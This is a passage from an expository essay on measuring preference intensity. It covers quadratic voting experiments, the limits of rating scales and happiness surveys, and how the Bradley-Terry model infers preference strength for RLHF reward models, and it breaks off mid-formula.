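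The Likert answers clustered at the ends of the scale, while the QV answers looked more like a bell curve. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, was −1.43 for the Likert answers on equal pay and −0.24 for the QV answers. The QV answers were more symmetrical on eight of the ten proposals.

The budget automatically produces some of the change in shape that Quarfoot and colleagues interpret as moderation. With 100 credits, someone who treats all ten proposals alike can cast only three votes on each, on a scale that goes up to ten, so a person who felt strongly about all ten would look like a moderate. The change does show that QV separates people who give the same answer to a Likert item, but this is useful only if those who cast more votes care more.

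People also worked harder at the QV survey. They spent an average of 132 seconds voting, compared with 102 for the Likert survey, and revised their answers about five times instead of once. Completion rates were still almost the same, at 65% for QV and 68% for Likert.

### Who acts on their opinions

Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether quadratic voting can distinguish people who act on their opinions from people who don't. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 Americans about ten issues, including gun control, a wall on the Mexican border, abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned each respondent one of three survey formats.

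| Format | What respondents did | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likert | Said whether they favoured or opposed a policy, then whether a great deal, moderately or a little | 7 |
| Likert plus importance | Also rated the issue's personal importance from 1 to 5; the researchers multiplied the two answers | 23 |
| QV | Spent up to 100 credits on votes for or against the ten policies | 21, though few people cast more than 7 votes on one issue |

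The researchers expected QV to help most on issues where people answer out of party loyalty. In the model in their online appendix, a Likert answer is a weighted average of what the respondent sincerely thinks and what a good Democrat or Republican would say. A respondent with plenty of credits gives the same answer under QV. If credits are short, the best QV answer is

QV answer = Likert answer × *w* / (*w* + *t*),

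where *w* is how much the respondent minds giving an inaccurate answer on that issue, and *t* is how tight the budget is. If *t* is 1, an issue with a *w* of 3 keeps three quarters of its Likert answer, while an issue with a *w* of 1 keeps only half. QV therefore gives a better picture of sincere opinion if people mind most about accuracy on the issues where party loyalty matters least to them. This is plausible, but the model can't establish it.

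To find out, the researchers gave respondents chances to act. Right after the survey, respondents learned that 40 of them would each win $100. Each respondent decided how much of the prize to give, if they won, to one of four advocacy groups that campaigned for or against gun control or immigration.

Four months later, 1,569 respondents took two more tests. In one, they could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. In the other, they chose how much lottery money to give to a political independent, and could change the amount after hearing that this person had supported immigration and opposed gun control. Few people hold both views, so most respondents had to decide which mattered more to them.

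For each behaviour, Cavaillé and colleagues put the survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much the behaviour changed from one end to the other. A larger change, or steeper slope, means the format better separates people who act from people who don't. The table shows how much steeper each slope was than the slope for Likert items alone, in standard deviations of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | QV | Likert plus importance |
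|---|---|---|
| Donation, gun control | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Donation, immigration | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Length of letter, minimum wage | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Length of letter, abortion | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Punishment, in dollars | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Punishment, as a share of the first gift | 0.98 | 0.38 |

QV did clearly better than Likert items at predicting donations. On gun control, counting gifts to the opposing side as negative, the gap in donations between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters was about $20 (0.59 standard deviations) wider under QV. The later tests had fewer respondents, so their results are less certain. QV did significantly better for the abortion letters and for punishment as a share of the gift, but no better for the minimum-wage letters.

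In the main analysis, adding a question about importance to Likert items did not significantly improve predictions of any of the six behaviours. A follow-up analysis, which accounted for the way the budget links a person's votes, found a significant improvement for the two donations taken together. QV still predicted donations better than the importance question did, but the difference was not significant in the later tests.

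A steeper slope doesn't always mean better information. If an analyst moved every Likert answer halfway towards the middle of the scale, the slope would double, but the answers would contain no new information. QV answers are closer to the middle, so part of QV's advantage may come from the scale. Cavaillé and colleagues conclude that the noise in the QV results grew along with the signal, which left the signal-to-noise ratio fairly stable.

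Other evidence suggests that the number of votes does carry information. On the Likert scale, most men and women strongly favoured equal pay. Under QV, the more votes respondents cast for equal pay, the more likely they were to be women. People who had recently had children, or planned to, cast more votes for paid parental leave. Political scientists have often found that self-interest has little effect on people's opinions about policy. These results suggest that self-interest affects how much people care about a policy more than which side they take, so a Likert item can miss its effect.

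Donations and letters are imperfect measures of intensity too. With 40 winners among roughly 4,000 respondents, a promise to give away $50 cost only about 50 cents on average. The researchers later realised they could not use tax-exempt funds for political donations, so the winners kept the full $100, but respondents didn't know this when they chose. The average letter about the minimum wage was 76 characters long, roughly one short sentence, and some people write more easily than others.

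Respondents could donate to only one group, so someone who cared deeply about guns but even more about immigration might give nothing to either gun group. This restriction resembles the QV budget, so the donation test may favour QV.

QV also lost more data, with 10 of every 100 attempts to take the survey giving no usable response, compared with 4 in the other formats. More people dropped out, and more took the survey twice, perhaps because they understood the method better the second time. Respondents had to switch between two websites for the QV questions, so technical glitches may explain some of the loss. The researchers found no sign that the people they lost under QV differed from the rest in politics, age or education.

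### The budget and the price

Cavaillé and colleagues left open whether QV works because people have to compare issues or because each extra vote uses more credits than the last. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), a team at the University of Illinois, offer some early evidence in *I Can Show What I Really Like*. They ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One was about which social causes the government should fund, and the other was about which aspects of a video mattered most to viewers.

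Participants answered with either QV or Likert items. They then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would give to each of the same causes, or put towards each aspect of the video. The QV answers matched these amounts significantly better than the Likert answers, with a medium to large effect.

The size of the budget also mattered. According to the team's own summary, Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), votes cast with medium and large budgets matched people's donations better than votes cast with small ones. One likely reason is that people can buy only whole votes. Someone who cares about three causes in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1 can express this exactly with 35 credits by buying 5, 3 and 1 votes (25 + 9 + 1 = 35). With 9 credits, she has to settle for something like 2, 1 and 1.

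QV answers may match donations partly because both tasks ask people to divide a limited amount among the same options. A preliminary third experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation. When people had a fixed budget but paid the same price for every vote, their answers matched donations no better than Likert answers did. Quadratic prices without a budget did no better than Likert items either. Crowd Dynamics Lab concludes that QV needs both the budget and the rising price. That conclusion is a little strong, because a version that does not differ significantly from Likert items is not necessarily worse than QV.

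Long lists make QV harder to use. Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for civic technology, used QV in 2019 to choose among 136 proposals. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested QV surveys with either 6 or 24 options on 41 people in a laboratory. Some participants used an ordinary list, while others sorted the options into ones they leaned towards, leaned against or felt neutral about before voting.

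People who sorted the options first spent more time on each one but jumped around the list less. In interviews, they said they thought more about what they wanted and less about the mechanics of voting. The study measured effort and behaviour, so it doesn't show that sorting first made the votes more accurate.

### Four propositions in California

Surveys test whether QV measures intensity. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, estimated how often QV would change the result of an election and whether the change would be for the better. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians on Mechanical Turk and asked how they would vote on four measures that campaigners were preparing for that year's state ballot. The measures concerned bilingual education, police cooperation with immigration authorities, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects.

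They compared QV with storable votes, a simpler system that gives people extra votes to use on whichever decisions they choose. In this version, each person had one regular vote on every proposition and one bonus vote to add to any one of them.

Suppose the ballot about night deliveries also asks about a playground, which matters more to Ana, Ben and Cy than the deliveries do. They use their bonus votes on the playground and cast only their three regular votes to open the street. Dee and Eve use their bonus votes on the street, which stays closed by four votes to three. If Ana, Ben and Cy had nothing more important to vote on, they would also use their bonus votes on the street and open it by six votes to four. As under QV with a fixed budget, the result on the street depends on what else is on the ballot.

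Casella and Sanchez thought full quadratic voting would be too hard to explain in a short online survey, so they offered four classes of votes instead.

| Colour | Propositions voted on | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This is close to QV with four credits, which would give 1 vote on each of four propositions, about 1.15 on three, 1.41 on two or 2 on one. Unlike QV, it forces people to give equal weight to every proposition they vote on. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed, to encourage people to take the choice seriously.

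Before seeing the new voting systems, all participants divided 100 points among the four propositions according to how important each was to them. The researchers used these points to judge the results. If *W* is the total number of points on the winning sides, *R* is the total expected from tossing a coin for each proposition, and *W*(best) is the total if the side with more points always wins, a voting system captures

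(*W* − *R*) / (*W*(best) − *R*)

of the possible surplus. Tossing a coin scores 0% on average, and always choosing the side with more at stake scores 100%. On the street, where the two sides have 6 and 10 units at stake, a coin toss gives an average of 8. Keeping the street closed scores (10 − 8)/(10 − 8), or 100%, and opening it scores −100%.

In the actual votes, majority rule, QV and storable votes all gave the same results on all four propositions. The closest result was on immigration, which failed under QV by 124.4 to 124.6. One vote in each group is weak evidence of how the systems would do in general, so the researchers simulated more by drawing people at random from each group, allowing repeats, to form 10,000 new electorates of the same size. They also tried four assumptions about how people vote, ranging from what participants had done to a mixture of ideal and random choices.

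By chance, majority rule worked much worse on immigration in the group with storable votes than in the group with QV. The researchers therefore recalibrated the simulations so that both groups had a similar spread of opinion on that proposition. The table gives the averages over all four assumptions. A minority victory means the side with fewer supporters won at least one proposition.

| Result | QV | Storable votes |
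|---|---|---|
| Surplus captured by the new system | 98% | 91% |
| Surplus captured by majority rule in the same simulations | 91% | 84% |
| Simulations with a minority victory | 38% | 29% |
| Share of those that lost welfare compared with majority rule | 17% | 22% |

Each system gained about seven percentage points over majority rule. Most minority victories raised total welfare, but in about one in six of the QV simulations with a minority victory, total welfare was lower than under majority rule.

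These gains are not firmly established. In a later version of the study, *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez combined the two groups instead of recalibrating them. QV then captured 97% of the surplus, storable votes 94% and majority rule 89%. The differences in average surplus were not statistically significant in these simulations or in the original ones. The evidence was clearer that QV produces more minority victories than storable votes.

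Some of the harmful minority victories seem to have come from people putting too much weight on a single issue. In the QV group, 40% chose the red vote, but only 24% should have done so given their points. When Casella and Sanchez gave everyone a regular vote on each proposition in addition to their QV votes, minority victories in the original simulations fell from 30% to 19%. The share of minority victories that reduced welfare fell from 31% to 18%, and the average surplus barely changed. A council worried about mistakes could combine QV with an ordinary ballot in this way.

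Everyone gets 100 points, however much they care overall, and QV also gives every voter a fixed budget. The researchers are therefore judging QV by a standard that shares one of its main assumptions. If supporters of a proposition cared more about politics in general than its opponents did, neither the votes nor the points would reflect it. The simulations also drew on only about 300 people in each group, and nobody campaigned, formed alliances or opened extra accounts.

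### Councillors and legislators

In a pilot study in Brisbane, Australia, Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested whether QV surveys would change what politicians do (*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*). They surveyed residents with either QV or Likert items, depending on their suburb, and sent summaries to city councillors. The councillors' votes tended to follow residents' views about equally closely in both cases, with a slope relating the two of 0.74 for QV and 0.71 for Likert items. There were only about 25 councillors, and Bassetti and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. A better survey is unlikely to influence a councillor who votes with the party or distrusts surveys.

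The Democratic caucus in Colorado's House of Representatives had more spending bills than it could fund, and in 2019 it used QV to rank 107 of them. A yes-or-no vote would have helped little, because members tend to support most of their party's bills, and a list of approved bills doesn't show which to fund first. According to Gitcoin's page on quadratic voting, members received equal budgets of voice credits and voted anonymously online.

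In January 2024 a court ruled that the anonymous voting conflicted with Colorado's open meetings law. Because the objection was to secrecy, it would also have applied to an anonymous ballot with one vote per member, but not to a QV ballot with members' names on it.

But putting names on the ballots makes vote trading easier to enforce and lets party leaders see who did not support their favourite bills. Secret ballots protect ordinary citizens from such pressure, but legislators represent voters, who can't hold them to account without knowing how they spent their credits.

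## What a rating on a scale says about strength

On a rating scale, people report directly how strongly they feel. The psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the format in 1932. Researchers assign a number to each possible answer. Cavaillé and colleagues, for example, used a scale from −3 for the strongest opposition to +3 for the strongest support.

Researchers usually add up or average the numbers assigned to answers on a scale. This assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from "neither" to "somewhat" means as much as going from "somewhat" to "strongly". It also assumes that a label means the same thing to everyone who picks it.

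### The same answers with different codes

Suppose the council asks the five residents to rate night deliveries on a five-point scale, from "strongly oppose" (−2) to "strongly favour" (+2). Ana, Ben and Cy somewhat favour them (+1 each), and Dee and Eve strongly oppose them (−2 each). The ratings add up to −1, so the street stays closed, which is the right result.

But the labels only have an order, so codes other than 1 are also reasonable for "somewhat". In the table, "strongly" stays at 2 while the code for "somewhat" changes.

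| Code for "somewhat" | Three supporters | Two opponents | Total | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +2.4 | −4 | −1.6 | closed |
| 1 | +3 | −4 | −1 | closed |
| 1.5 | +4.5 | −4 | +0.5 | open |

The result flips once "somewhat" counts for more than two thirds of "strongly". In the example, we know the best code is 0.8 because Ana's gap is 2 units and Dee's is 5, but a real council wouldn't know those gaps. It would still learn more from the answers than from a ballot, since the opponents chose a stronger word than the supporters did. But its estimate of how much stronger their feelings are would depend on numbers it picked itself.

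### Distortions in the answers

Even well-chosen codes can't separate people who feel differently but give the same answer. This often happens at the ends of a scale. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), workers on Mechanical Turk rated a language model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and a large proportion of them got a 7. Someone who has given a good answer 7 has no higher number left for a better one. Party loyalty adds to this problem in political surveys, where people who merely follow the party line can pick the same label as people who care intensely.

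People also differ in how they use a scale. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants scored answers from language models by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the researchers hid from the participants so that the numbers wouldn't influence them. In 40 cases, two or more people had rated the same answer to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. When one person rated an identical answer more than once, the scores were only 5.8 points apart. Some of the disagreement between people must be about the answers, but the scores alone don't show how much.

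Differences in how people use a rating scale can be visible even in a small group. In a user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of a computer-controlled system, and some used more of the available categories than others.

The meaning of a label can also shift with its context. Dee might "somewhat" oppose night deliveries just after a question about a motorway, and "strongly" oppose them after a question about flower beds. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of answers shown one at a time and ratings of the same answers shown in pairs. For 58% of 500 pairs, the two sets of ratings differed on which answer was better, with a tie counted as a possible result. The researchers suggest that people notice different qualities when they see two answers together.

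Raters may also be rating different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Checking whether raters repeat their own answers won't reveal this, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

Finally, as on a score ballot, respondents give up nothing by choosing a strong answer. If Ana, Ben and Cy tick "strongly favour" instead of "somewhat favour", the total on the street goes from −1 to +2. Respondents can overstate their views this way without trying to sway the result. Cavaillé and colleagues note that an American who wants both balanced budgets and abortion rights has to compromise on one of them when choosing a party, but can strongly favour both in a survey.

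### Whether averages of ratings can be trusted

The sharpest dispute about ratings concerns happiness surveys, which governments use to guide policy. Bond and Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that these surveys can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average.

In a small example of the problem, ten people live on North Street and ten on South Street, and each says whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy".

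| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with codes 1, 2, 3 | Average with codes 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Street | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| South Street | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

All of North Street is at least "pretty happy", compared with 60% of South Street, but none of North Street is "very happy", compared with 30% of South Street. If *g*(1) is the size of the step from "not too" to "pretty" and *g*(2) the step from "pretty" to "very", North Street's lead is

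0.4 × *g*(1) − 0.3 × *g*(2).

North Street is ahead only if the lower step is at least three quarters as large as the upper one. If North Street had a larger share of people above each step, both terms would be positive, and no recoding that kept the ratings in order could put South Street ahead.

Fabian et al. (2024) point out that Bond and Lang separately argue that people who choose the same category can differ in happiness. The three "very happy" people on South Street might be ecstatic or barely happy enough to choose that answer. To handle this, researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, but Bond and Lang show that this assumption determines which group ranks as happier only if both groups have exactly the same spread.

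Suppose happiness *h* in a group has mean *m* and variance *s*². Replacing *h* with e^(*ch*), where *c* is any positive number, keeps everyone in the same order and gives the group a new average of

e^(*cm* + *c*²*s*²/2).

The variance now raises the average, and it matters more as *c* grows. If one group has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.2, the second group has the higher average after stretching for any *c* above 1. When the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, −e^(−*ch*) reverses the order instead. The survey answers fit the original and stretched versions equally well.

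Bond and Lang tested nine well-known areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for a firm ranking. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that the choice of curve determines whether men have become happier relative to women, and whether an American programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods made them happier.

One response is to check the numbers against behaviour. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for years to study what they call "get-me-out-of-here" actions, such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. The lower people's satisfaction, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. According to the University of Oxford's *Feelings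 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, a single rating generally predicted these actions better than income, education, marital status and other such facts combined.

Ratings with a meaningful order could predict behaviour even if the steps between them were uneven, so only the straight-line relationship between ratings and leaving bears on Bond and Lang's argument. That line supports equal steps if the chance of leaving falls evenly as underlying satisfaction rises. This seems a reasonable guess, but nobody can observe underlying satisfaction to confirm it.

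### How uneven the steps are

For *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026 to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The respondents then placed a marker for each number on a line to show how far apart they had understood the numbers to be. The markers started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer.

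The researchers summarised each person's spacing as

*C* = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest possible standard deviation).

A *C* of 0 means all steps are equal, and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. The average in the preferred analysis was 0.17. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. The task was demanding, but other methods gave similar figures. When people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, *C* was about 0.14.

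Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 results from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. For about 60% of the results, some order-preserving recoding could reverse the direction, which bears out Bond and Lang's warning. The share fell to about 25% when recodings were limited to those no more uneven than people's average spacing between categories. Such recodings could reverse hardly any of the papers' main findings that were significant at the 5% level. They also found that differences inside a category mattered little in practice, since a continuous scale and one with separate categories gave almost the same results.

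Ratings were much less reliable for comparing the sizes of effects. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, assuming equal steps on the scale implies that about $226,000 a year in extra income would make up for being unemployed. With a *C* of up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Across the papers that measured both effects, plausible recodings moved the average ratio of unemployment's effect to that of income from about −2 to −5.

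This is a serious problem for measuring preference intensity, which is a matter of relative size. In the street example, counting "somewhat" as 1.5 gives a *C* of 0.29, but the result already flips at about 0.19, close to the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur found. They used sliders to test numbers from 0 to 10, and people may space words like "somewhat" and "strongly" less evenly than numbers.

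The problem extends beyond happiness. Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the exercise on 16 papers that used scales for trust, risk aversion, political preferences and other attitudes. Some recoding could reverse between 44% and 58% of these papers' results, compared with 41% of wellbeing results in the same journals.

Comparing medians instead of averages avoids the problem. The median ignores how far the other answers lie from the middle, so no order-preserving recoding changes which median is higher. But in the street example, the median answer is "somewhat favour", so the council would open the street, as it would after an ordinary ballot.

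Response times may offer a better solution. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a proposal by the economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, based on the finding that people answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two categories. A quick answer of "very happy" therefore suggests more happiness than a slow one.

### Correcting for personal scales

Even if each step on a scale represents the same difference in strength for a given person, ratings still can't be compared between people, because each person may have their own zero and unit. Comparing someone's ratings before and after a change removes the effect of different zeros but not of different units, so a person who spreads their ratings widely will seem to care more than one who keeps them close together.

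Where everyone rates the same things, researchers can estimate personal habits from the pattern of scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, recommend a family of models named after the statistician Georg Rasch. In a typical version, the log-odds that a rater picks category *k* over the one below it are

*q* − *r* − *t*(*k*),

where *q* is the quality of the thing rated, *r* is the severity of the rater and *t*(*k*) is how hard that category is to reach. If one rater scores everything low, the model attributes this to severity and leaves the estimates of quality alone. Sachdeva and Boudol applied Rasch models to ratings of hate speech and found that language models differed from human raters in both severity and their use of the scale.

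Each resident, however, is rating the effect on their own life. If Dee rates night deliveries much lower than Ben does, she may be a harsher rater or she may lose more sleep, and no model can separate these explanations from that answer.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, correct for differences in how people use rating scales by adding calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. Any difference in the answers to these questions should then come from how people use the scale. Their method estimates a person's "shifter", or where they centre their ratings, and "stretcher", or how widely they spread them. These correspond roughly to the zero and unit of the person's scale.

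The council could play all five residents the same two recordings of traffic and ask them to rate how loud each one is from 0 to 100. Suppose Ana answers 40 and 60, and Dee answers 20 and 80. Dee's ratings are three times as far apart, so a 30-point drop in her rating of the street would count the same as a 10-point drop in Ana's.

Benjamin and colleagues found that about 3,350 people on Mechanical Turk differed substantially in how they used rating scales, and that these differences were related to demographic characteristics. A difference in average ratings between groups may therefore partly reflect how the groups use numbers. Kaiser and Lepinteur, however, found that how unevenly people space the steps of a scale has little to do with who they are. The two findings are compatible, since people can space their steps evenly and still use different parts of the scale.

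Two specialists reviewed the method for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), and both rated it very highly. The Unjournal also published a reviewer's caution that calibration questions are costly to add to a survey. A deeper limit is that the method assumes that people who stretch the scale for traffic noise also stretch it for their own wellbeing, and that the recordings sound equally loud to Ana and Dee.

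### Ratings of language models' answers

When people rate a language model's answers one at a time, the difference between any two ratings implies how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Rating five answers gives a difference for all ten pairs.

Ratings can also help compare the strength of preferences across prompts. Suppose a rater gives a 7 to the accurate health advice from Whitfill and Slocum's example and a 1 to the dangerous advice, but gives a 7 and a 6 to the two answers that differ only in spelling. The gap between the ratings is then six times as large for the health advice. Choices between two answers to the same prompt don't contain this information, and ratings contain it only if the rater uses the scale the same way for both prompts.

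Bansal and colleagues used ratings to train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgments to score answers. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained the model to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the ratings. Any unevenness in the scale's steps therefore carries over to the scores.

They also tested whether ratings and direct comparisons agree. Thirteen people rated answers one at a time, and another 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called it a tie. The researchers combined three people's judgments on each item and compared the results for 500 pairs.

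| Ratings against comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Rating and pairwise comparison gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. About 33% would have matched by chance, given how often each method produced ties and winners. But most of the mismatches involved a tie, and when both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. Some of the mismatch arose because different people did the rating and the comparing, and people disagree. Even people doing the same comparison task agreed only 62.7% of the time, counting half credit when only one of the two called a tie.

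In some cases, the method seems to have changed what people valued. For one pair of answers, the people comparing them preferred the dense answer to the dull one, while the people rating them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

Whether people judged by rating or by comparison also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by an AI model, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

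One person's choices and ratings can also conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people chose one option but put a higher number on the other. They suggest that people often form a preference on the spot, and that some ratings express no real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from data on language models, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would have largely cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in one direction.

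*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings against pairwise comparisons by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, so differences between people couldn't explain differences between the methods. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap was largest for the more subjective qualities.

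But the comparisons gave scores in arbitrary units, and a landscape's score could not be compared with a flower painting's. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and set the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without those paintings, two standard ways of turning comparisons into scores gave noticeably different numbers. All the paintings now share a 1-to-5 scale, but its steps are equal only if the steps between the experts' ratings were equal.

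No study has yet matched this design for people judging language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) comes closest in size, with 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed under both methods, even about answers with similar average ratings. An average of 3 out of 5 can mean that everyone found an answer acceptable, or that half loved it and half hated it.

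Equal ratings can record that neither of two answers is better, which a forced choice can't do. Experiments with AI judges, which developers use as a cheaper substitute for people, suggest that this is a clear advantage. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two language models scored pairs of answers on a 10-point scale and gave both answers almost the same score, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points. When the same models had to choose between the answers, they often picked a different winner if asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) reports that AI judges were also more easily swayed by an assertive or wordy style when they compared answers than when they scored them individually.

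## What a binary comparison says about strength

A single choice between two options records only which one a person prefers. Repeated choices can also indicate how strong the preference is, because people are inconsistent. Someone who picks tea over coffee 99 times out of 100 probably has a stronger preference than someone who picks it 60 times.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a measuring method on this idea in 1927. In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the version that AI developers now use. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, and it now carries their names.

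### From noisy values to win rates

Suppose each option has a fixed value *u* to a person, but she perceives that value with a random error *e* each time she considers it. She picks whichever option looks better at that moment, so A beats B when

*u*(A) + *e*(A) > *u*(B) + *e*(B).

Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model follows if they have a slightly lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, in which an error falls below *x* with probability exp(−e^(−*x*)). Let *d* be the difference *u*(A) − *u*(B), and let *y* stand for e^(−*e*(A)). B loses if its error is below *e*(A) + *d*, which has probability exp(−*y*·e^(−*d*)). The Gumbel distribution gives *y* a density of e^(−*y*), so averaging over *y* gives

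P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(−*y*) × exp(−*y*·e^(−*d*)) d*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *y* runs from zero to infinity. This is the logistic function. Solving it for *d* gives

*d* = ln(P / (1 − P)),

the log-odds of choosing A. The difference *d* is called the margin.

| Share of choices for A | Margin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | infinite |

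The model therefore infers the strength of a preference from how inconsistently a person chooses. Its predictions can also fail. If someone picks tea over coffee 75% of the time and coffee over milk 75% of the time, each margin is 1.10 in log-odds. The two add up to 2.20, so she should pick tea over milk 90% of the time. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can fit preferences that go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. With ten options, the model has to fit 45 win rates with nine score differences.

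The size of a margin also depends on the assumed shape of the errors, especially when preferences are strong. Under both Thurstone's bell curve and the Bradley-Terry model, the margin at a 75% win rate is about 2.7 times the margin at 60%. But the margin at 99% is 4.2 times the margin at 75% under Bradley-Terry and only 3.4 times under the bell curve.

### The noise scale

The formula above assumes errors of a standard size. If a person's errors are *s* times as large, the chance of choosing A becomes

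1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*s*)).

The noise scale *s* describes how erratic the person's choices are. Choice frequencies depend only on the ratio *d*/*s*, so a large gap *d* judged erratically can produce the same frequencies as a small gap judged steadily.

Suppose Ana and Dee each answer the question about night deliveries many times. Ana's gap is 2 units and her noise scale is 1, so she chooses an open street 88% of the time, a margin of 2. Dee's gap is 5 units, but her noise scale is also 5 because she answers after night shifts, so she chooses a closed street 73% of the time, a margin of 1. In the model, Dee's preference therefore appears half as strong as Ana's, although it is two and a half times as strong.

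Noise can also vary between questions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt to a language model its own noise scale, which might be larger when the instructions are unclear. Multiplying a prompt's noise scale and all the gaps on that prompt by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged, so binary choices can't separate the two. Standard training avoids the problem by assuming a single noise scale for all prompts and raters. Khorasani and colleagues use raters' statements about strength to help estimate a relative scale for each prompt, but they don't claim to recover the raters' actual noise.

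Whitfill and Slocum use their spelling and medical examples to argue that this ambiguity matters in practice. In each example, the better answer wins close to 100% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

A small gap between two answers can give a large margin if the noise scale is much smaller. When the answers differ only by one misspelt word, any error in judging their shared content affects both equally and cancels out, leaving very little noise. A gap of 0.2 with a noise scale of 0.04 gives a margin of 5, the same as a gap of 100 with a noise scale of 20.

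### When one option always wins

If A wins all 20 of its comparisons with B, no finite margin fits best. A margin of 5 predicts an occasional loss, a margin of 10 predicts fewer, and the fit keeps improving as the margin grows.

When one option wins every comparison, the estimated gap between the two options' scores grows without limit unless researchers restrict it artificially. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 language models a choice between shorter and longer versions of the same task. Where one length always won, they added a few invented wins and losses in equal numbers to keep the logistic fit from diverging. Another common remedy is a penalty on large scores.

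Either remedy gives a finite margin, but its size depends partly on the remedy and on the amount of data. Adding one invented win and one invented loss turns 20 wins out of 20 into odds of 21 to 1, a margin of 3.04. With 200 wins out of 200, the margin rises to 5.30, although the preference is the same and only the number of comparisons has changed.

Near-unanimous choices cause a milder form of the same problem. If A wins 98 comparisons out of 100 instead of 99, its margin drops from 4.60 to 3.89. If it wins 50 instead of 51, its margin drops by only 0.04. Win rates therefore measure the strongest preferences least precisely.

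### How reward models fill in the margin

Most chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, raters compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model on their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. For each comparison, the developer adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

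−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))),

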